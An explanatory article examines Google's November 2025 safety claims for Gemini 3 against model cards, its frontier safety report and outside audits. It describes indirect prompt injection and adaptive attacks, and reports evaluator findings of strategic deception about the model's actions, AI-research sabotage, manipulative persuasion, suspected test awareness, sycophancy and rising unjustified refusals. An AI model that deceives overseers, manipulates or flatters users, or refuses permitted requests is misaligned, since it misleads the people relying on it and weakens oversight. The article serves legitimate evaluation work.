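# Google's Gemini 3 Launch Post and Its Safety Claims (November 2025)

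## What did Google claim about the safety of Gemini 3?

Gemini 3 is a family of large language models from Google. Google introduced it on 18 November 2025 in a blog post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (the launch post), and released the first model, Gemini 3 Pro, as a preview the same day. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote the opening note. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, signed the rest, including the part on safety.

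Google released the model in many products at once. Anyone could use it in the Gemini app, which Pichai said had more than 650 million monthly users. Paying subscribers could use it in AI Mode, which answers Google Search questions with generated text, and developers and businesses could use it through Google's cloud services. Gemini 3 was the first version to enter Search on launch day. Earlier versions had taken weeks or months to reach Google's most heavily used products, according to Reuters' *Google launches Gemini 3, embeds AI model into search immediately* (2025). Google also released Antigravity, a coding tool whose AI agents can operate a programmer's editor, command line and web browser, and Gemini Agent, which can organise an inbox or book local services. The safety claims matter more for products like these, because an attacker could use an email or web page that the model reads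 to make it take harmful actions.

Most of the launch post is about the model's abilities. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every major benchmark that Google reported. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, it also led all 147 models ranked at the time. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* documentation lists 26 March 2026 as the preview's discontinuation date.

### The wording and what it compares

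Safety takes up two short paragraphs near the end of the launch post, under the heading "Building Gemini 3 responsibly". In the first, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and wrote that it had undergone "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". They said it had "reduced sycophancy, increased resistance to prompt injections and improved protection against misuse via cyberattacks". The second paragraph covers who did the testing and refers readers to the model card. Neither paragraph includes any results, although Google gave benchmark scores to a tenth of a percentage point elsewhere in the post.

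Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is a short document that describes the model, its limits and its safety results. It refers readers to a longer Google DeepMind document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) (the FSF report). The Frontier Safety Framework is the company's set of rules for testing models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. It uses critical capability levels (CCLs), the points at which a model's dangerous abilities may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Below each CCL is an alert threshold, a test result that warns that the model may soon reach the CCL.

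In the safety section, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not name the model they were comparing Gemini 3 with. But "yet", "reduced", "increased" and "improved" only make sense as comparisons with Google's own earlier models, and the obvious baseline is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used for the capability comparisons in the same post. Testing these claims therefore requires running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading method. In its cyber tests, Google DeepMind instead gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and longer step limits than older models, and acknowledged that this prevents a strict comparison. Even matched conditions can mislead if one model recognises more often that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result.

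Increased resistance to attacks means an improvement over Google's previous model, which is different from ranking well against rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack works 40 times in 100 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 times against Gemini 3 Pro and 5 times against a competitor's model. Google's claim of increased resistance would be true, but a customer worried about that attack should still buy from the competitor. Gemini 3 Pro could also rank first among its rivals and be less resistant than the previous version. Google's claim could be true even if the company published nothing that would let an outsider check it.

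### What each claim would need as evidence

"Most secure" is the broadest of the claims and the hardest to pin down. Safety covers harm from any cause, and security is the part of it that concerns deliberate harm. A model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine to somebody who asked in good faith has failed at safety, even though nobody attacked it. "Most secure" therefore does not mean "safest", since a model could become harder to attack without becoming more reliable about medicine, or the reverse.

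Google uses "secure" in more than one sense. The security mitigations section of the FSF report describes how Google DeepMind guards the model's parameters against theft, which has little to do with how the model behaves in a conversation. But six months before the launch, the company's security team had made almost the same claim about the previous generation. Its *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025), published on 20 May, called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date" and tied the phrase to resistance to prompt injection. That usage is probably the best guide to what Google meant in November. Google DeepMind (2025) made the claim again on 11 December, when it described Gemini 3 as its "most intelligent and secure model to date".

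The May version came with a white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), in which Google tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 models against the same attack scenarios. The results are for the smaller Flash models, not Pro, but this is the kind of comparison needed to support the November claims. To fully support "most secure yet", Google would need such results for several kinds of attack, showing that Gemini 3 did better overall than each earlier model, and would need to describe any area where it did worse.

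The claim about the "most comprehensive" evaluations is about how much testing Google did. Evidence for it would be a list of the tests Google ran on each of its models, the areas of risk they covered, how long they lasted, and which outsiders took part. Without these lists for older models, nobody outside Google can check the comparison. Even a full list would not establish how safe the model is, since thorough testing can turn up bad results as easily as good ones.

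**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might congratulate an excited user on a business plan with an obvious hole in the budget. Earlier in the launch post, in a passage on the quality of the model's answers, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu promised that Gemini 3 Pro would tell users "what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear". That is a stronger claim than "reduced sycophancy", which would be true of even a small drop.

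Sycophancy can be measured in an answer's tone, by how much praise and padding it contains, and in its substance, by whether it changes under pressure from the user. Both matter because a model can stop complimenting users and still endorse a false belief. A fair test would ask both models the same questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. It would also need cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everybody would be rated the least sycophantic.

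**Prompt injection** is an attack that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model reads. In Google DeepMind's example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their latest emails, and one of the emails contains hidden text designed to make the assistant share private data. The user is the victim and may never notice. In a jailbreak, by contrast, users themselves write a prompt to get a model to break its own safety rules.

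The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of all attacks that succeed or the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same model could therefore be reported as having a rate of 5% or 64%, so a comparison between two models has to use the same measure and the same *k*.

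The kind of attack testers use matters just as much. Google DeepMind found that some defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks became much less effective against adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence, and warned that fixed tests alone give "a false sense of security". It also matters whether testers attack the model alone or with its safeguards in place. Google surrounds the model with filters and with prompts that ask the user to confirm an action, which may protect someone using the Gemini app but not a developer who builds on the bare model. Since Google wrote that "the model" shows increased resistance, the clearest evidence would come from running adaptive attacks on both models with the surrounding filters off, then again with them on.

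This claim is modest, because "increased resistance" leaves room for many successful attacks. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, acknowledged this in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The awkward phrase "misuse via cyberattacks" most plausibly refers to people using Gemini to attack others, for example by having it write code that breaks into a company's network. To show that protection has improved, testers would need to give both models the same harmful requests, some plain and some written as jailbreaks, and count how often an attacker gets usable help. They would also have to count refusals of legitimate security work, since a model could prevent all misuse by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. Tests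 of a model's hacking ability measure how much an attacker would gain if the protections failed. They still bear on the claim, because if a new model is better at hacking, its protections have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

### Outside testers and Deep Think

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in the launch post that the UK AISI and similar bodies had received "early access" to the model, and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and other specialists had supplied independent assessments. The UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Apollo is Apollo Research, a safety lab known for its work on deception by AI systems. Google did not say in the post what the institute did with its access or what any of the four named organizations found.

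There is little doubt that some outside testing took place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to the institute's existing work with the company on testing frontier models. The details are less clear. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January 2026 parliamentary question that cited the institute's access to Gemini 3 and asked whether other developers had given the same access. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. For outside testing to count as evidence, readers would need to know which version each tester had, for how long, what they tried and what they found.

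At launch, Google held back Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons at greater length, to take "extra time for safety evaluations" before offering it to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Google's claims about "Gemini 3" therefore covered a family that included one mode it said it was still testing. The model card now includes a statement that safety results with Deep Think were consistent with the original assessment.

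### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The model card drew attention in November partly because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". Critics said this broke public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish safety reports for major new models, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to be open about its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them.

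Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised to publish a fuller technical report once the model left preview.

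The complaint continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their work. Google replied that it stood by its reporting and that the UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5.

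Gemini 3 Pro was again only a preview, but this time Google released the safety documents with it. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the model card leaked slightly early, on the morning of the launch. The technology site The Stack was quoting from the FSF report the same day. Google also named some of its outside testers in the launch post, which partly meets one of the lawmakers' requests, but it gave no dates.

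### Launch-day coverage

Few reporters examined the safety claims. Reuters left them out, and Gizmodo's *Google Launches Gemini 3 Pro* mentioned only that Deep Think was waiting for its safety tests. Aryan (2025), in *Google launches Gemini 3, says new AI model grasps nuance, context better*, repeated the prompt-injection and cyberattack claims, attributing them to Google, as did heise online's *Google Releases Gemini 3 and Agent Platform*. Goldman also quoted them, but added that security experts had shared many examples of successful prompt injections against Gemini over the previous year.

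One article, SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini 3 AI model makes its long-awaited debut* (2025), overstated Google's claims. It said sycophancy was "significantly reduced", where Google had written only "reduced". It also presented the improvements as results of tests that included those by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, though Google had listed those firms as testers without attributing any finding to them. Finally, it described protection against misuse as resistance to "malware-based attacks", which implies that the model is the target of an attack, while Google's phrase more naturally means that the model is the tool.

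None of these outlets ran its own tests, and they could hardly have done so on launch day. They could read the supporting documents, though, and The Stack did, recommending the FSF report to its readers as a quick way to temper the hype.

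## What evidence did Google publish?

Google published no measurements for two of the launch post's specific claims, those on sycophancy and prompt injection. Neither the model card nor the FSF report contains a result for sycophancy, and the card does not mention prompt injection. Google DeepMind wrote in the FSF report that its guardrails "fortify models against prompt injection attacks" and listed five defences: classifiers that look for injected instructions, "security through reinforcement", the removal of suspicious links and formatting, requests for user confirmation, and security notices to users. It gave no attack success rate with or without these defences.

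Google (2025) had listed the same five defences in a security blog post in June, when its newest models were Gemini 2.5. The second item in that post is "security thought reinforcement", so the wording in the FSF report looks like a copying error. Google may have improved all five defences by November, but the same list applied to Gemini 2.5, so it can't show that Gemini 3 is harder to attack.

Google had published attack success rates for the previous generation, Gemini 2.5, so readers could see how much it had improved. One attack in Google's white paper, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, keeps refining its most promising prompt injections until one works. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

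In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published more detail than Google had. It gave prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of product, by number of attempts, and with safeguards on and off. VentureBeat compared this with Google's disclosure for Gemini 3, which it summed up as "relative improvements only". That summary overstates what Google disclosed about prompt injection, where it used the word "increased" but gave no relative figure.

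### The model card's safety scores

In the model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five automated tests, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the published evidence.

| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −10.4% | Better |
| Multilingual safety | +0.2% (non-egregious) | Slightly worse |
| Image-to-text safety | +3.1% (non-egregious) | Worse |
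| Tone | +7.9% | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% (non-egregious) | Worse |

*Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a later card from Google DeepMind, uses the same five rows and labels which direction is better. Lower is better for the three safety tests and for unjustified refusals, so a minus sign in those rows means an improvement. Higher is better for tone. Gemini 3 Pro therefore broke Google's content rules less often than its predecessor when it answered text prompts, but more often when the prompts included images. It also refused more borderline requests that it could have answered safely.

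Google reported the changes in percentage points without giving the underlying rates. A fall of 10.4 points could be a drop from 11% to 0.6%, or from 50% to 39.6%. Readers can't work out the rates from older model cards, because Google had changed the tests and warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones.

Google labels changes in the wrong direction "non-egregious" when it considers them minor. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false alarms or not egregious. Google did not define "egregious" or say how many of the flagged answers were both real losses and egregious.

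Google said in summary that Gemini 3 Pro "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". That is fair only if the text result counts for much more than the other two safety results, which both got worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Gemini 3* that text matters most, but he was disappointed by the refusals because Gemini models already had a reputation for declining harmless requests.

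Google describes the tone score as a rating of the "objective tone of model refusal", which has little to do with sycophancy. A model could score well by declining requests without a lecture and still flatter users in all its other answers.

Besides the automated tests, specialists from outside the development team attacked the model by hand (red teaming). They found its content safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google also wrote that it had widened this red teaming to cover more issues outside its strict policies. This gives some support to the claim of the "most comprehensive" evaluations, although Google didn't publish a list of what it had covered before. Google also retired some of its older cyber tests, which it said added little.

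Google named two main risks in the card: the model may get worse over long conversations, and it is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Google wrote that the model handled jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but that they remained "an open research problem". It gave no figure for the improvement. This admission is in some tension with the claim "our most secure model yet" but does not contradict it.

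### No critical capability level, but a cyber alert

Most of Google's evidence concerns severe risks. In the FSF report, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL. The model met an alert threshold only in cybersecurity, so that area best shows how Google draws conclusions from test scores.

The cyber CCL is the point at which a model gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". To work out what that help would involve, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It asked experts what resources attackers had used at each stage and how much of the work AI could take over. From this it drew up a list of key skills, such as finding information about a target, building hacking tools and staying hidden.

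Google and an outside partner then built 50 challenges to test those skills, 12 of them hard. Each hard challenge covers one step of an attack at a professional level, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of many attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the cyber alert under the previous version of the framework.

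Some of the rise may come from the test conditions. Only Gemini 3 Pro had a web search tool, a tool for reading long files on Linux and a Python tool on Windows, and it could take more steps. However, it had fewer tries at each challenge than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 75 compared with 100. Gemini 3 Pro also used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both. Without them the score would be 9, still well above 6.

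Google based its finding that the model was below the CCL on a second set of 13 challenges. These simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to break in, explore the network and then break into something else. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which is good evidence that it could not run such attacks alone in Google's set-up. The result is weaker evidence about how much the model would help a human attacker, because a model that got through most of the stages would also score zero. Google called the results preliminary and did not publish scores for partial progress.

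The cyber tests found that the model can do more for an attacker than before. Google gave no figure to support the launch post's claim of better protection. It described a policy under which the model should refuse concrete help with an attack but may analyse publicly known flaws, discuss defensive coding and answer general questions about offensive security. It also wrote that its mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed" and that red teams continually test them against jailbreaks. It did not publish the red teams' results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether protection improved faster than the model's hacking ability.

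Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for chemical and biological risks, although Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous generation's extended reasoning mode, had. But Google had revised its framework in between, describing the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro also scored clearly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. The lack of an alert therefore reflects the new standard, which may well be better, and does not indicate that the model has less knowledge.

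The model stayed substantially below the alert threshold on AI research tasks. It solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges.

### The manipulation study and FAR.AI's test

In one of its two tests for harmful manipulation, Google counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, partly in simulated conversations where another chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help the user reach a decision, but Google did not say how often.

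Google then ran an experiment with 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured how far their opinions moved and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Both Gemini models beat the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google reported that neither came near the alert threshold.

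Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), writing for the safety research organisation FAR.AI in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, object that a result can be "not significant" simply because the study was too small. On one measure of changed opinions, Gemini 3 Pro's average effect was more than double its predecessor's, but the error bars nearly filled the chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model really is more persuasive. That seems to be the best guess about opinions, though a weak one. Mowshowitz noticed that the new model did worse than the old one on the measures of behaviour.

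FAR.AI's own test measures whether a model will try to persuade someone of something terrible when a prompt tells it to. The topics include mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 35% of the time, while the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were close to zero. The standard prompt included a line about a research study and one urging the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those lines, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

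The result depends heavily on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time at low effort and about 25% at high effort. The high-effort rate is below the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would be too strong to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is always worse than its predecessor. But 25% is still far above the rates for its two rivals, which Kowal and colleagues found stayed near zero at any effort level.

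The launch post made no claims about persuasion, and the test counts attempts to persuade without measuring whether they would convince anyone. It does show that the improved text score in the model card guarantees little. Google's automated tests found fewer violations overall, but an outside group still found a category of harmful request that the model would usually accept at low effort.

### What the outside testers found

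Google named four outside testers in the launch post, but the FSF report refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" and doesn't attribute any finding about Gemini 3 Pro to a named tester. Readers can't tell who tested what, or how many groups worked on each risk.

The findings are mostly mild. In chemistry and biology, testers thought the model might save trained people time but would do little for novices, and might even set them back. In cybersecurity, they found it faster than humans at some well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones. Another evaluation used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Overtly harmful answers were rare, though Google did not give the rate. Testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but could not do so reliably when the task had many steps.

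External evaluators tested whether the model would mislead a user or developer about the actions it took. They reported a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that such deception could occur in rare situations when people use the model as an agent, and that this might have "user experience impacts". Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model is not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

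Google deserves some credit for publishing this finding. But it did not describe the circumstances or say how often the deception occurred, so readers cannot check whether it was "rare". Its reply also covers only severe harm. Mowshowitz agreed that the model posed no catastrophic risk, but pointed out that even occasional deception can do practical damage to people who rely on the model. An agent that falsely reports having run a safety check can cause trouble even if it isn't stealthy. Apollo may be the source of the finding, given its speciality, but Google does not say so.

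All of the outside testers worked on what Google calls a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google reasoned that their results carry over because the final version showed no material change in capability. That argument is sensible for hacking or virology but less convincing for deception, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Further training can change those tendencies without making the model more capable.

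### Mowshowitz's criticism of the missing results

Mowshowitz found the FSF report "highly frustrating to read" because of what Google left out. He wanted to know how often the model used manipulative tactics, how the new cyber challenges worked, and whether the mitigations had held up in testing. Google also cited a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories of how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological work, but it published none of the results.

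His best example comes from the manipulation study. Google reported its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that the chatbot changed someone's mind with the odds that the flashcards did. The highest for Gemini 3 Pro was about 3.6. That could mean the chatbot persuaded about 3.5% of people when the flashcards persuaded 1%, or about 78% when the flashcards persuaded 50%. Google did not publish the flashcard rate, so readers can't tell from the ratio alone how persuasive the model was.

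Mowshowitz concluded that the missing numbers "must be pretty bad", but that doesn't follow, because a company might withhold figures if its lawyers are cautious or if details of a cyber test would help people cheat on it. The concern about cheating would not apply to the flashcard rate, though, and it is hard to think of another safety reason for withholding it.

The report is also more open in places than Mowshowitz's criticism suggests. Google disclosed the number of attempts each model had, the extra tools it gave Gemini 3 Pro and the two shortcuts, all of which make its headline result less clear-cut. It also published extracts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that included suspicions that it was in a test. Mowshowitz did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem, but he complained that Google told readers less than Anthropic or OpenAI would have.

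### Later Gemini documents

Google kept publishing model cards after November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 18 more for Gemini models, dated up to 5 November 2026. The format changed little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, has the same five automated tests and no figure for sycophancy or prompt injection. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of severe-risk testing and mitigations. The September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash also has no figure for sycophancy or prompt injection, though Google DeepMind disclosed in it that multilingual safety had worsened by 5.4 points. After Google updated its framework in April 2026, Google DeepMind's page about the framework still listed only one safety report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

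The bigger change came with Gemini 4 in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) devoted a whole post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, to the model's safety and security. Gemini 3 had got two paragraphs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has a section on how Google measures resistance to jailbreaks, with separate parts for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. Google did not publish its results from this kind of testing a year earlier. The report also includes an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. None of the headings before that assessment mentions sycophancy or prompt injection, although figures for either could appear under a broader heading.

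## Was Gemini 3 Pro less sycophantic?

Gemini 3 Pro was probably less sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because it flattered users less. The evidence comes from outside Google, because Google published no figure and did not say what kind of sycophancy it had measured. The kind matters because researchers use the word for several behaviours.

A sycophantic model can give in on facts, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. It can praise users or their work more than they deserve. It can also approve of bad conduct, such as lying to a friend, or reinforce a delusion, such as a user's belief that they have overturned physics. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and found that 44 covered open agreement with users' errors of fact or logic, while only 12 covered open praise of users' abilities, character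 or work.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. SycEval measures how easily models back down when a user disputes a fact, and Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested. On ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate people who ask for personal advice, Gemini was the least sycophantic. These results don't distinguish between versions of Gemini, but a claim of "reduced sycophancy" could be true on one of these tests and false on the other.

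### Keough's audit of three generations

The closest match to Google's claim is an audit by an independent researcher, Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, who gave the same prompts to eight models from the Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 generations. The 350 prompts fall into seven categories:

- faulty logic
- false assumptions about the world
- false statements backed by a claim of expertise
- requests for help with something unethical
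- requests for approval of past misconduct
- requests for approval of a lifestyle choice
- demands for praise

Each model answered every prompt in three ways: with no extra instructions, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer instruction to check the facts and choose a stance before answering. An AI judge scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal.

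| Measure | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sycophancy, no extra instructions | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Demands for praise that the model challenged, no extra instructions | 72% | 43% | 63% |
| False claims of expertise that the model challenged, all conditions | 97.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |

The generations contain different mixes of large and small models, so comparing Pro with Pro is fairer. Across all three conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.94 for sycophancy and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.42. On demands for praise without extra instructions, the score improved from 4.15, the worst of any model, to 3.19, which is still above the middle of the scale.

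Google's choice of baseline also helps its claim. Sycophancy had risen sharply between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, so Gemini 3 mostly reversed that increase. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and older model, averaged 1.43, almost exactly the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3.0 was worse, however, at challenging false claims of expertise. It failed to challenge 7.3% of them, compared with 3.8% for Gemini 2.5. Both rates are low, but deferring to someone who falsely claims to be a doctor could do more harm than overpraising a poem.

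Keough also found that flattering responses can score well on safety. In one prompt, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model agreed and called the user "a visionary". The judge gave this the worst possible score for sycophancy but counted it as a pass on refusal, because the user had not asked for anything harmful. Nearly a fifth of all responses passed on refusal while scoring 3 or more for sycophancy. Keough did not examine Google's own tests, but a fall in content violations, like the one Google reported for text, could happen without any fall in flattery.

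The audit has serious limits. Keough used Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge, so the model graded its own responses, and it received the lowest average sycophancy score of the eight models. To check for favouritism, he had another model, DeepSeek V3, score 582 of the responses. Gemini was the harsher judge, and in the batch that covered all three generations, it was harsher on each by about the same amount. Self-grading is therefore less likely to explain the improvement. However, Keough's software could switch to another Gemini model as judge, and he did not record which model judged each response.

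The human check is much weaker. Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were members of his family. They rated only 73 responses, and their sycophancy scores correlated with the judge's at just 0.23. Keough also reused the same prompts throughout, which makes his published error margins too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The gap between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 is still clear after correcting the margins.

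The audit is also limited by its prompts, which were all adversarial and mostly written by another AI model. It includes no cases in which the user is right, so it may have rewarded models just for disagreeing. It is still the best public evidence on Google's claim, but it is more reliable on the direction of the change than on its exact size.

### Anthropic's comparison using Petri

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

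Anthropic used a development version of Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Its *System Card* (2025) describes 362 investigations of each model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as auditors. Anthropic averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro scored low for sycophancy (lower is better), but Anthropic showed the scores in a chart without giving figures.

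Anthropic designed the test and competes with Google, so any bias would probably favour Claude and can't easily explain Gemini's good score. The definition of sycophancy matters more. In its own audit, Anthropic defines it as "unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas", whereas Keough's hardest prompts demand praise. A model that rarely flatters unprompted but does so when asked would do well on Petri and badly on those prompts, which fits Gemini 3 Pro's results.

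Petri also averages over all its scenarios, including those that give a model little reason to flatter anyone. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which introduced an updated version in January, warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models and mean little as absolute rates. A low score therefore does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro rarely flatters people.

In another test, Anthropic took 260 turns from real conversations in which Claude models had been sycophantic towards users who seemed disconnected from reality, and had newer models write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had reached a new low for sycophancy on Anthropic's automated audit. This result concerns Claude, but a model from any company could likewise do well in new conversations and still fail to correct earlier sycophancy in an existing one.

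### Long conversations and delusions

Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, measures this danger more directly. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi-K2, plays a trusting user who may chase conspiracy theories or show signs of mania, and GPT-5 judges the responses. The tested model gains points for contradicting harmful statements or recommending professional help, and loses them for flattery or for affirming delusions. In early results, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

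One early reader of the leaderboard described Gemini 3 Pro's overall result as middling and perhaps slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with less sycophancy. This matches Keough on the direction of the change, but it adds little evidence because it is second-hand and gives no figures.

A simulated user may also behave differently from a real one. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It took 589 conversation histories from these transcripts and had each model write the next reply. Every model, including those from the Gemini family, produced less delusional and sycophantic content than the original transcripts contained, partly because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly.

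Moore and colleagues did not find steady improvement in newer or larger models across all the behaviours they measured. Some harmful behaviours had become less common, but their rates remained high. Gemini 3 Pro's better response to demands for praise is therefore weak evidence that it would be safer for someone in a delusional spiral.

### What users reported

Mowshowitz formed a much less favourable view from using the model. He called it "a vast intelligence with no spine" and wrote that it tends to give the answer the user seems to want, sometimes at the expense of the truth. When he tried to talk with it instead of giving it tasks, he found it sycophantic and dishonest.

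Mowshowitz took the phrase from Gemini 3 Pro itself. In a conversation about consciousness, another user had suggested that the model was being sycophantic, and it agreed. During the same conversation it went from denying that it was conscious to claiming that it was. He recognised that if the model says whatever the user wants to hear, its agreement that it was sycophantic is unreliable too. Its reversal on consciousness is better evidence, because it changed its position under very little pressure.

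Mowshowitz was more cautious about flattery in particular. He had not noticed a problem, but he had learned to ask neutral questions, which gave the model little opportunity to flatter him. Another user complained that it had called his hobbyist code "world class", but Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who used it to help understand his son's cancer treatment, found it "not afraid to tell you when you're wrong".

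These reports are useful for finding faults, but they can't show whether sycophancy fell, because the users didn't ask Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions. People are also more likely to post about strange responses than ordinary ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from where people used the model. Researchers usually test models through an API, the direct connection for developers, while most people use an app that adds its own instructions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between the two in 56 conversations with ChatGPT models, and something similar could be true of Gemini. In Keough's audit, the short instruction to challenge false premises cut the average score on demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28 across the eight models, so an app's instructions could easily matter more than the change between generations.

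### Did the model behave better because it suspected a test?

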